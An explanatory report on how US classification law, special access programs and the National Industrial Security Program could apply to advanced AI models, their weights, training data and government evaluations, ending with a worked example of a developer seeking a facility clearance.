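# Classifying Advanced AI Systems: Industrial Security, Special Access Programs and How Secrecy Is Lifted

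## Government secrecy and the parts of an AI system it can cover

Classified information is information that a government has formally decided to protect because its disclosure could damage national security. Private companies build much of what governments want to keep secret, so a body of rules known as industrial security allows them to hold classified information once the government has cleared them. The most sensitive work goes into special access programs, which admit only a short list of people. These arrangements are decades old, and how far they can apply to advanced AI is a newer question. Commercial developers build advanced AI largely with private money, sell it to the public and, since 2024, have also supplied it to the American government's classified networks.

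### Levels, clearances and compartments

American presidents have mostly set the rules of secrecy by executive order, a written instruction to the executive branch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, these orders typically set out who in government may classify information, which levels and markings they may use, who may see the classified information, and how the secrecy ends. The same paper puts the system's cost at $8.8 billion in fiscal year 2009, excluding the intelligence agencies.

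The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs classification. It defines three levels by the harm an official could reasonably expect if the information were disclosed: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage, and where there is significant doubt about the level, the lower one applies. The order does not quantify "serious" or "exceptionally grave", so the choice of level remains a judgment.

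Only an original classification authority, an official who holds the power by office or by written delegation, may decide for the first time that a piece of information is classified. Everyone else who handles the material, including a contractor's engineers, does derivative classification, which means carrying the existing markings over into any new document that repeats or reveals the secret. No company can classify anything on its own authority. A developer that keeps its model secret has a trade secret, which it may publish whenever it likes, whereas the government decides whether classified information can be released.

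Under the 2009 order, a person needs an official finding of eligibility (commonly called a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need-to-know to see classified information. Need-to-know is a decision within the executive branch that the person requires the specific information to perform or help with a lawful and authorized government function. A university researcher with a Top Secret clearance is therefore not entitled to read a classified evaluation of an AI model just because it bears on her own work. An official must first decide that a government task requires her to read it.

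A classification level reflects how much harm disclosure could cause, while a compartment limits access to one subject to people approved by name. Two engineers with Top Secret clearances may be unable to discuss their work with each other because each works in a compartment the other has not been admitted to. A special access program is a formal arrangement of this kind. The order defines it as a program with safeguards and access rules beyond those normal for information "at the same classification level". A program's contents therefore still carry one of the three ordinary levels, not a level "above Top Secret" as is popularly thought, but fewer people may read them.

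### What there is to keep secret in an AI project

A government might want to keep one aspect of an AI model secret while leaving the rest public. Secrecy could apply separately to the model's weights, the know-how behind it, the data that went into it, its test results, the fact that it can do a particular thing, and the uses people make of it.

The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model. They form a file, so a single theft can permanently end their secrecy, and the owner may not notice because the original is still there. Unlike most military secrets, weights can stay secret while millions of people use the model through a website. Most leading developers already offer public access this way and keep their weights private. An open-weight model has no secrecy left to protect here, since anyone may download its weights. RAND, an American research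 institute, rates the protection of weights on a five-level scale, from security against amateurs to security against the most capable states. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, a Reuters story of December 2026, cites a Financial Times report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that placed both companies at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify the report. If it is right, classifying those weights as Top Secret would change little until someone also rebuilt the defenses around them.

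Algorithmic insights, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better, sit in people's heads, and other people can arrive at them independently. Secrecy therefore only delays their spread, and nobody can say beforehand for how long. For example, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported a joint statement in which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that researchers at the two companies had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. These findings concerned cryptography rather than training methods, and two American companies with comparable tools are more likely to make the same discovery than a laboratory without such tools. Still, ordering one of the companies to keep silent would not have kept the weaknesses hidden for long.

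Training a model on classified data can make its weights classified too. In March 2026 The Decoder, an online publication about AI, relayed an MIT Technology Review report that the Defense Department was discussing secure facilities where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models could take classified documents as input but could not be trained on them. An operator can delete an input document afterwards, but training on a document alters the weights, and there is no dependable way to remove its influence or to be sure that a clever question will not extract some of its text. Under the plan, the department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need clearances to access it.

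Test results are hard to classify because they describe both the model and the systems it was tested on. At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told colleagues that an AI tool had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours, citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). Twelve days later an unnamed official confirmed a milder version, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The most sensitive part of that result was the location of the vulnerabilities, which is information about government networks. That information becomes less useful to an attacker as engineers fix the vulnerabilities, but the finding that Mythos is good at breaking into systems stays true for as long as the model exists.

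The test itself can also be secret. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for the cyber capabilities of AI models, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Classifying the test is reasonable because developers who know the questions can train for them, and attackers can infer what the government fears. That reasoning does not apply to the rules for conducting the tests. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, said there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the program works. Results can also go unpublished without being classified. The Commerce Department's small AI testing center has stopped publishing its reports, according to the Associated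 Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), and Congress began asking why in August.

The existence of a capability can be the most valuable secret about an AI system, because a rival who learns that something is possible knows the search is worth funding. It is also the hardest secret to keep while warning the people at risk. Officials and companies tried to do both in the encryption episode. On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that leading AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and it urged operators of sensitive networks to move to newer standards faster. According to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a U.S. official would not name the companies, and the nature of the breakthrough remained unclear. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet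 infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed in a post cited in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* that his company had been briefed on something important and could not yet give all the details.

Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic came forward. By then bitcoin had plunged, and an official had felt obliged to say publicly that nobody needed to hoard food. The companies said that the weaknesses did not affect the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and that they had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when", as Caputo and colleagues reported. An adversary can also learn from such reassurances where to look. None of these accounts mentions a decision to classify the discovery, so companies and agencies may have kept it quiet by agreement alone.

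Finally, secrecy can cover how a system is used. The prompts, answers and purpose can be secret even when the model is an ordinary commercial product. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis Harris and Cho wrote for Congress, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported applications of Anthropic's Claude models in national security agencies. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* also cites reports that American forces used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in the attack on Iran. Such operations tend to become less secret over time because outsiders can see their effects. Anthropic had asked for exceptions covering fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, but a supplier without access to the classified work has little ability to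 check whether a customer keeps to such terms.

### How a model enters the system

American law has no "industrial security asset" category under which the government could place all six of these together. Officials classify information and clear companies to hold it. Unless a statute provides otherwise, the 2009 White House order allows only the three levels as labels for classified information. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which has its own statute and label. The useful question about a given model is therefore how, if at all, it or some part of it becomes classified information in the hands of a cleared company.

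Commercial models most often come into contact with government secrecy when copies of them run on classified networks, which does not make the models themselves classified. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, announced in August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI was selling o3 to the public at the same time. Harris and Cho write that by May 2026 the Defense Department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Much as with a commercial spreadsheet program on a classified network, the files people make with the model may be classified and the machine needs guarding, but the product sold to the public is unchanged.

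Training a model on classified data would be different, because the secrets could then be in the weights, and that copy could not go back to ordinary customers. This is presumably one reason the Pentagon plans to have separate military versions. A government might also commission a model itself. If a contractor comes upon information that seems to need protection, the 2009 order requires the contractor to guard it as if it were classified and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. That procedure covers government contractors, licensees and grantees, but it does not obviously cover a developer that finds something in work it has paid for itself. Whether the government can classify such a finding depends on a legal test of ownership and control, which is the subject of the next section.

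### What the public record shows

As of early December 2026, there is no public record that the American government has classified any commercial frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its time). The June 2026 White House order classified the benchmarking process but not the models, and it disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing. Even severe limits on access to a model do not by themselves make it classified. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), for example, cites an Axios report that developers' own employees would have limited access to a model during government review.

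The lack of any report of a classified model is stronger evidence that none exists if the classification would be hard to hide. Classifying a model already on sale would be much harder to hide than classifying one that was never sold, because millions of users would notice if it disappeared. When the administration told Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals away from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the company switched both off for all customers, and the Associated Press was reporting the dispute within the month. Even the tests on classified networks became public, through a senator. The lack of any report is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has classified the models the public already uses.

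Official silence is almost useless as evidence of whether the government has a military version of an AI system that exists only on its own machines, since officials would be silent either way. Some special access programs are unacknowledged, which means that their existence is secret and officials will not confirm it. The rules also allow limited oversight of such programs. The Information Security Oversight Office supervises the whole classification system, but under the 2009 White House order an agency head may let only the office's director and one other employee have access to a program, or only the director if the program is extraordinarily sensitive.

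Unreleased company models add a further uncertainty, because outsiders could not tell a classified model from one that officials have never heard of and so cannot classify. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, points to reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June 2026 without coming under export controls. It wants developers to disclose systems of that strength at any stage of development.

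## When an AI model counts as classified information

Under the 2009 White House order, an official may classify information only when four conditions hold. The official must be an original classification authority. The government must own the information, control it, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must concern one of eight listed subjects. The official must reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. Private companies build and own most advanced models, so most hard cases depend on the condition about ownership and control.

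The order was still in force in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) described it in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) as the source of the rules for Confidential, Secret and Top Secret information. The Defense Department has since begun to change its own procedures. In October, the deputy secretary ordered a pilot that will use AI tools to help classify and declassify documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. A department's memo cannot alter the four conditions, but a president can replace the order without Congress, as happened in 2009 when the president revoked the 1995 order and issued the current one.

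### The four conditions

The first condition is easy to meet. The president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials the president designates can classify information, and they can delegate that power in writing. According to ExecutiveGov, an Air Force notice put the number of officials with this power in the hundreds and cited high error rates and frequent overclassification. The 2009 order requires these officials to take yearly training, including on how to avoid overclassification, but doesn't require them to understand the technology they are classifying. It suspends the authority of those who miss the training without a waiver.

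The order states the ownership condition twice, in its list of conditions and in its definition of "information". Knowledge that the government does not own or control, and neither produced nor commissioned, is not "information" under the order, however dangerous it may be. The order does not define "control". On a narrow reading, the government controls information when it has the right to decide who may see it. On a broad reading, possession of a copy might be enough. The difference matters a great deal for a commercial model on a government computer, but hardly at all for a war plan, which the government both wrote and holds.

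The list of subjects covers nearly all AI work. It includes weapons systems and military operations, intelligence methods and cryptology, weapons of mass destruction, and scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security. It also includes the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems and infrastructure relating to national security. A general model that writes software, answers chemistry questions and finds security flaws touches on several of these subjects.

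The damage condition is more demanding. The order defines damage as harm to the national defense or foreign relations of the United States, so not every harm an AI model could do will count. A model that helped swindlers empty pensioners' bank accounts would hurt many people but would not obviously meet this definition. The official must also record a concise reason that cites at least the relevant subject. An official could fairly easily describe the damage from releasing a model that can find flaws in a missile's guidance software. Saying that a model is far more capable than the last one does not describe any damage, though it may be a good reason to investigate whether releasing the model would cause any.

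An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify something must leave it unclassified. Nobody can sue the government under that rule, because the order expressly rules out any right to do so.

### Forbidden reasons and basic research

The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not need protection. These rules concern the official's purpose, which is often mixed. Suppose an agency buys a model that then fails badly in a military exercise. The failure embarrasses the agency, and an enemy who knew of it could exploit it. An official can say she is classifying a report on the failure to keep it from the enemy, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether her real reason was to avoid embarrassment.

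The rule on competition is awkward to apply to AI. An official who classified a training method mainly to keep one American developer ahead of another would break it. If the aim were to keep the method from the Chinese military, the official could claim an ordinary national security purpose, but this would also keep it from American rivals. The subjects that can be classified also include economic matters relating to national security. The order gives no guidance on how to separate commercial from military advantage when both come from the same knowledge.

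Another rule protects basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security" from classification. The protection is strong for a study of distant galaxies but probably weaker for AI research, because a better training method helps both a hospital's model and a targeting model, and an official could call that a clear relation to national security. A stricter reading would require a link to a particular military or intelligence use. That reading seems more sensible, because almost any general advance in computing could help an army somehow, and the rule would otherwise protect hardly any computer science.

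Officials who knowingly, willfully or negligently break these rules face sanctions ranging from a reprimand to removal. People with authorized access to the information can also challenge its classification and appeal to a panel of senior officials and experts. The appeals process is slow. In August 2026, ISOO put the panel's backlog at more than 1,200 appeals, over half of which had reached the panel because an agency missed its own deadline. An outside researcher who suspects an agency of hiding an embarrassing test result cannot bring such a challenge but can request a declassification review.

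### How secrecy spreads to new material

Material that reuses an existing secret does not need a new decision under the four conditions. Marking such material is called derivative classification, and it covers "paraphrasing, restating, or generating in new form" what is already classified, as well as copying it. An analyst who puts a fact from a Secret report into her own words must therefore still mark her briefing Secret. She also lists her sources and applies the longest period of secrecy among them. She often works from a security classification guide, in which an original classification authority has set out which elements of a subject are classified and at what level.

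Officials can also classify a collection of individually unclassified facts, which the order calls a compilation. They can do so only if the combination reveals an association or relationship that meets the four conditions and that the separate items do not reveal. For example, a laboratory's electricity use, recent hires and orders for computer chips might each be public, but a table that lines them up by date could reveal when a secret AI project began.

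Language models complicate this rule because they are good at connecting scattered facts. A model trained entirely on public text might, if asked the right questions, piece together information that no single web page contains. However, the ownership condition applies to compilations too, so this ability would not allow an official to classify a private company's model. It could matter for a model that the government commissions. If analysts chose a set of commercial satellite images to train the model, each image might be on open sale while the selection showed which sites they were watching. A classification authority could then treat the training set as a classified compilation, and would have to decide whether the model reveals the selection.

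### A commercial model on a classified network

The best documented case of a commercial model entering a classified setting is OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its own reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer, where researchers from the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share it. According to a Vox account quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with an armed escort and locked metal briefcases that held the weights.

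The escort is poor evidence that the weights were classified, since OpenAI had commercial reasons to guard them. Once the model was installed, Los Alamos National Laboratory began using it for secret work. The laboratory's planned uses included studies of how plutonium ages, and Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reported that the model had access to some of the country's most sensitive scientific data on nuclear weapons. Neither the laboratory's announcement nor OpenAI's addresses the legal status of the installed copy.

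The order's conditions suggest that the weights themselves probably stayed unclassified. OpenAI produced o3 for its customers in general, and nothing public suggests that it transferred ownership. The remaining question is whether the government controls the weights. The laboratory holds the copy and decides who can log in to the machine, which might be enough on the broad reading. It is not enough on the narrow reading, because the government cannot decide who else may have the weights.

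The narrow reading fits better with how classification works. Classification applies to information rather than to a particular disk, and OpenAI kept the same weights on its own commercial servers. If an official had classified the weights at Los Alamos, the same numbers would have been secret there and ordinary business property on OpenAI's servers. The official would also have had to describe the damage from disclosing them. Disclosure might have done some damage, since a foreign government with the weights could run o3 without OpenAI's safeguards, but the damage would have been the same if the model had never been sent to a laboratory.

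An answer from o3 that restates the contents of a classified file is classified by derivation. The order requires an identifiable person to apply the marking, so the researcher who uses the answer must mark it. If the model produces a sensitive idea that is in none of the files, an original classification authority must decide whether to classify it, unless a classification guide already covers it. Much of the material at Los Alamos also falls under the separate statute on nuclear weapons information, which applies without an official's decision.

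OpenAI's later arrangement with the Defense Department gives the government a weaker claim to control. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reported in March 2026 that the models would reach the department's classified network only through the cloud. OpenAI said it would keep full discretion over the safety systems around the models and that its own cleared employees would stay involved. The department can use the models on those terms, but it would be odd to say that it controls the weights.

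### A model trained on classified data

The ownership condition is easier to meet if a company trains a model for the government on the government's secrets, as it would under a Defense Department plan reported in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the department would first try the method on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed. Earlier contracts had covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data. The article does not cover who would own the resulting weights, but the government's claim would not depend on owning them, because a contractor would have produced them for the government.

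It is unclear how far the plan has gone. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials had shared details of early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models. Tuning means further training for a particular use. Engineers could tune a model on unclassified manuals, so the phrase does not establish that anyone has trained one on classified information.

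If they do, any weights that incorporate the secrets, restate them or express them in a new form will be classified by derivation. MIT Technology Review, in a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, warned that surveillance reports or battlefield assessments "could become embedded into the models themselves". There is good evidence that this happens with ordinary text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2021) got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to print hundreds of passages from its training text word for word, including some that had appeared in only one document. Later work by Carlini and others found that larger models memorize more, and that models are more likely to reproduce passages that occur more often in the training data.

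These experiments do not show that a model stores everything it was trained on, since most training text does not come out word for word. An agency could show by experiment that a model contains a particular secret, but it could hardly show that the model contains none, because a cleverer prompt may later extract one.

Paraphrase also counts as revealing classified information, so word-for-word copying is too narrow a test. A model that never repeats a sentence from an agent's report still reveals the secret if it correctly answers a question about where a missile battery is hidden. A model that learned only the layout of intelligence reports might reveal nothing, even if every document in its training set was Top Secret. The legal question is therefore what someone can learn from the weights, and the classification of the training data is only a guide to the answer.

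Anyone with a model's weights and suitable computers can question the model, even though nobody can learn a secret by looking at the weights themselves. An encrypted file is also unreadable, but it is useless without its key. The order's definition of access covers the "ability or opportunity to gain knowledge" of classified information, so someone who can question a model that might reveal a secret arguably has access to that secret already, whether or not they ever ask.

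The safest rule would be to treat the weights as classified at the highest level of anything in the training data until an authorized official decides otherwise. But one Top Secret report in a large set of Secret ones would then put the whole model out of reach of people cleared only for Secret. The model's marking would also have to include a list of sources, in this case an inventory of the training set, and the longest period of secrecy among them. Need-to-know is a worse problem, because a filing system can keep one program's documents from another program's staff, but a model trained on both might answer anyone's questions about either. An agency could train a separate model for each group of users, or keep the most sensitive documents out of training and let the model read them only for users who have access. Both options would lose some of the benefit of training on everything.

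Three nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have built a prototype AI model without pooling their data, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. They used federated learning, in which each laboratory trains the model on its own data and sends the others only the updated weights. Software then averages the weights into a single model before the next round of training. An official at the agency that funds the work said the agency would need to train models repeatedly on "our classified datasets", but the article does not describe the prototype's data as classified.

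The laboratories don't have to move their data under this method, but the weights still contain whatever the model has learned from that data. The laboratories signed a memorandum on how to manage the data and transfer the weights, which suggests they did not regard the weights as harmless. Sharing weights among three institutions that all do secret work is also far less risky than releasing them to the public. The project is therefore no evidence that weights don't reveal secrets in their training data.

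### Government tests of a private model

A government test can produce classified information about an AI model while the model itself remains unclassified. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's AI testing center. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements support testing in classified environments and allow CAISI to test models before release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators from several agencies could see what the models could do. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024, which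 CAISI later renegotiated.

A report that government employees write on such a test meets the ownership condition because the government produced it, even though the model itself does not meet that condition. An official would still need to describe the damage that disclosing the report could cause. That would be easy if the report explained how to make the model design a weapon, or if it revealed the questions in the classified benchmark that the president ordered in June. It would be harder if the report gave only a score. The test would not change the status of the model's weights, because the evaluators only borrowed the model.

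A developer's engineers may need the details of a classified report to fix the problem it describes, but only those with clearances and a need-to-know can read them. A cleared employee who repeats a classified finding in the company's published safety report has disclosed classified information. If the company's own tests had already shown the same thing, however, the company did not derive its knowledge from the government's report, and the order gives officials no obvious claim to it. A developer would be prudent to record what it knows before the government's testers arrive, since it may later have to prove that it knew something first.

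The agreements' stated aims include voluntary improvements to the companies' products, so some findings must reach the developers in a form they can use. The order helps a little by saying that when only a small part of a report is classified, that part should go in a separate addendum whenever practicable, which leaves the rest unclassified. But if a journalist requests an unclassified report under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency may still classify it after receiving the request. To do so, it must review the material document by document, and its head, deputy head or senior official for classification must direct the decision or take part in it.

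Who made a finding matters less when it concerns the government's own systems. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026), relaying the Associated Press, reported that the exercise in which Anthropic's Mythos found weaknesses in secure government systems was part of Project Glasswing, a defensive effort Anthropic announced in April. The model belonged to Anthropic, but the weaknesses were in networks the government owned, and the order lists system vulnerabilities among the subjects that can be classified. Officials could therefore classify a description of those weaknesses while people outside government kept using the model that found them.

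### A model no agency has paid for or handled

If a company trains a model with its own money, on data it obtained for itself, and no agency has handled the result, the model fails the ownership condition. This is true however dangerous the model is, because the order has no exception for important information. An official who was certain of grave damage would need some other legal power.

An agency's purchase of access does not obviously change this, because a model that the company sells to everyone was not produced for the government in any ordinary sense. If the agency instead contracted for a special version, that version could be classified while the original remained on sale. Government secrets could also reach a company's model by accident. If officials gave cleared engineers a classified list of dangerous experiments so that the model could refuse to help with them, training on that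 list might leave traces of it in the weights of an otherwise private product.

The order could extend much further if "control" means the power to decide who has access. The government might then gain control of a private model simply by restricting who may use it, and could classify it. The administration's instruction to Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals away from two models would be such a restriction. But under this reading the ownership condition would hardly limit anything, since officials could meet it by issuing an order of their own. The wording also makes more sense if "control" refers to information the government holds for some reason other than ownership, such as a report from an allied government. The broader reading is possible because the term is undefined, but it is a weak basis for classifying a company's main product.

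Even if an official classified such a model, the order's own sanctions apply only to government employees and the government's contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. Leading developers that sell to the Defense Department are contractors and could lose their access to classified information, but a start-up with no government business would have no such access to lose.

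## Industrial security: what a company must do to hold classified work

A company that wants classified work from the US government must agree to follow a body of security rules, and the government can end the arrangement if the company breaks them. The rules are part of the National Industrial Security Program, which President George H. W. Bush created in 1993 with Executive Order 12829. Before then, an estimated 21 agencies had each imposed their own requirements, according to the preamble to the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). A contractor working for two agencies might have needed two types of safe for the same kind of secret.

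The manual is now a federal regulation. Five agencies supervise the contractors it covers, and the largest group answers to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department. In 2020 DCSA oversaw about 12,500 cleared entities, counting branches and subsidiaries separately. They ranged from some of the largest American companies to one-person firms with a single classified contract, so an AI laboratory would not be too small to join.

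### From sponsorship to clearance

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance, the official finding that it may have access to classified information. *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, requires an agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor the company. The company must also need the access for a legitimate government purpose. A developer that only wanted to guard its own weights to government standards would not qualify. A developer cleared for some other reason could not use its clearance in advertising.

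Sponsorship usually begins with a contract. Agencies normally sponsor only the winning bidder, unless bidders need to see secrets to write their bids. The contract includes a security specification, which at the Defense Department is DD Form 254. It lists the classification guides that apply and identifies the specific information the company must protect. In an AI contract, an official's choices on this form would matter a great deal. The official could include the training data and test results but leave out the company's ordinary model, or could also include methods that the company's engineers developed during the project.

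The company also signs a security agreement that commits it to following the rules and allowing inspections. Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice. A company that gives up its clearance must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. If the company has a model trained on government secrets, this material would presumably include the model's weights.

Three officials need clearances at the level of the company's facility clearance: the senior manager with ultimate authority over the facility, the officer who runs its security, and the head of its insider-threat program. One employee may hold more than one of these posts. The government also looks at everyone else who has a majority stake or the power to influence the company's management or its classified work. Under the full rule in the eCFR, it can require these people to obtain clearances or let the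 company's board exclude them. To exclude someone, the board must affirm that the person will have no access to classified information and holds no position from which to "adversely affect" the classified contracts. A board could affirm this more easily of a finance director than of a chief scientist from abroad who decides how the company trains all its models.

Before a company with a facility clearance can store classified material, the government must separately approve its safeguards, such as secure rooms and containers. The government must also authorize each computer system that will process the material. A company that runs these systems on its own premises must appoint a cleared and technically competent manager for them. A developer whose engineers see classified material only inside government buildings does not need its own secure rooms or authorized computer systems, and its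 engineers follow the host agency's procedures while they are there.

A company cannot easily predict how long the process will take. Section 117.9 sets no deadline for the government's decision, although it allows an interim clearance while full investigations continue. Companies with foreign owners face a further review. *FOCI and the SF-328*, a July 2026 article on a job site for cleared workers, points out that DCSA publishes no start-to-finish figure for resolving foreign ownership problems. Vendors often quote six to eighteen months, but the article reports finding no primary source for those ranges. Even six months would be a long wait in a field where leading developers release several new models a year.

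### Foreign owners and what the government does about them

Every company seeking a facility clearance must fill in Standard Form 328, a certificate about its foreign interests. eCFR's *§ 2004.34 Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* defines a company as under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. That power can come from shares, influence over board appointments, or a contract.

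Foreign shareholding alone does not meet this test. A foreign fund that owns five percent of a developer and has no special rights might matter less than a foreign partner with no shares but a contractual veto over where the developer builds its data centers. There are few fixed thresholds. Corporate Compliance Insights, in an article about the space industry, describes DCSA as judging the totality of the circumstances and having broad discretion over how to respond.

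A company under FOCI cannot have a clearance until it has a remedy in place. The remedies are listed below from mildest to most severe for the foreign owner.

| Remedy | When the government uses it | What the foreign owner keeps | Limit on the company's classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign investor cannot elect a director and has no right to one | Its ordinary rights as an investor | None |
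| Security control agreement | The investor has a right to a board seat but does not effectively own or control the company | A director and a voice in the business | None |
| Special security agreement | The foreign interest effectively owns or controls the company | A director and a voice in the business | Further review before access to the most sensitive categories |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The foreign interest effectively owns or controls the company, and the government wants it out of governance | Its financial stake, with no say in governance | None |

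*FOCI and the SF-328* says that the remedies that most restrict the foreign owner place the fewest limits on the company's classified work. Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, cleared American citizens exercise the owner's votes, so the company has no foreign director from whom it must withhold information. A special security agreement leaves a foreign director on the board. The U.S. Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments* explains that the agency may then have to determine that releasing "proscribed information" to the company serves the national interest. Proscribed information includes Top Secret information, nuclear weapons data and everything in special access programs. Congress has removed this step for certain companies whose parent companies are in Australia, Canada or the United Kingdom.

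Most of these remedies also change how the board works. An archived page from DCSA's predecessor, also called *FOCI Mitigation Instruments*, describes a committee of cleared directors, some from outside the company, that oversees classified and export-controlled matters. ISI's *How FOCI Boards Work*, a guide for defense contractors, explains that these outside directors must be American citizens with no earlier involvement with the company or its foreign owner. They owe the company the usual duties of a director, but they must also insulate its classified work from the foreign shareholder. ISI attributes friction with the rest of the board to this double role.

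ISI's *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs* reports, from the firm's own experience, that DCSA now asks even companies with board resolutions for a catch-all compliance document.

The Defense Department wants companies without clearances to report foreign ownership too. Under a rule it proposed in May 2026, any contractor or subcontractor with a department contract worth more than $5 million would have to report its FOCI status, as The National Law Review explains. The rule would cover unclassified contracts, so a developer that sold the department only an office assistant under a contract of that size would have to disclose its foreign investors.

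### One developer, worked through

Suppose an AI developer is incorporated in Delaware and has offices in San Francisco and London. A Gulf state's investment fund owns six percent of the company and has no right to a board seat. Half the company's researchers are not American citizens. It rents cloud data centers, where it trains its models and runs a public chatbot. The Defense Department wants it to train a version of one of its models on Secret intelligence reports.

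The company would first have to decide where to put the work. If it used a branch office, the head office would need a clearance at the same level, and the chief executive would probably have to be the cleared senior manager. If it set up a separate American subsidiary, DCSA would assess parent and subsidiary separately and might decide that only the subsidiary needed a clearance. The parent could then be formally excluded, much as an individual director can be. If the parent supplied the subsidiary's model, staff and money, DCSA might not accept this, because the parent could easily affect the classified contract. The London office could not hold a clearance under either plan, since a cleared entity must be located in the United States.

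**Investors.** Ownership duties apply to the whole legal entity that holds the clearance, because a company has no separate shares for its classified work. The company must report material changes in its foreign interests, as well as any talks that could reasonably lead to foreign control, while those talks are under way. Putting the classified work in a subsidiary would not avoid these duties, because the FOCI test covers indirect power and the fund's stake in the parent would still count. The fund's current stake would probably require only a board resolution. If the fund negotiated a board seat in the next funding round, the company would have to update its certificate and might need a security control agreement. A developer that raises money every few months would often have to file such reports.

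**Hiring.** The citizenship rule would probably be hardest on this company. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* states that non-citizens do not qualify for a security clearance. They can at most receive a Limited Access Authorization, which goes no higher than Secret, covers one program and ends when the program does. Before applying for one, the company needs an export license or an official decision that it may disclose the information to that person. It also needs an approved technology control plan, which sets out who may have access to controlled technology and how the company keeps everyone else away from it. The company might do this for two or three indispensable people, but it could hardly do it for half its researchers. If the intelligence reports were Top Secret, a Limited Access Authorization would not allow anyone to see them.

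The best available figures suggest that the problem is general. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites a count in which 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Neither figure measures citizenship. The 70 percent includes naturalized citizens, who can hold clearances, and American-born researchers who studied abroad. The share of researchers whom the citizenship rule excludes must therefore be smaller, and no leading developer has published that share for its own staff.

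The industrial security rules would not stop the company from employing non-citizens on its public product, but problems arise when that work overlaps with classified work. If the classified training run failed, for example, the engineer who wrote the faulty code might be a Canadian who is not allowed to see the error logs. Her cleared colleagues would have to fix the code without her, or describe the fault to her without revealing anything about the data.

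**Computing.** The public chatbot could stay on its rented servers, but the classified training could not run there. If the company rented machines for that training, the cloud provider would become a subcontractor with access to classified information and would need its own facility clearance. The company could sponsor the provider after getting its own clearance, but it would be simpler to use a provider that was already cleared or to train the model on the government's computers. In either case, the newly trained weights would have to stay inside the secure system.

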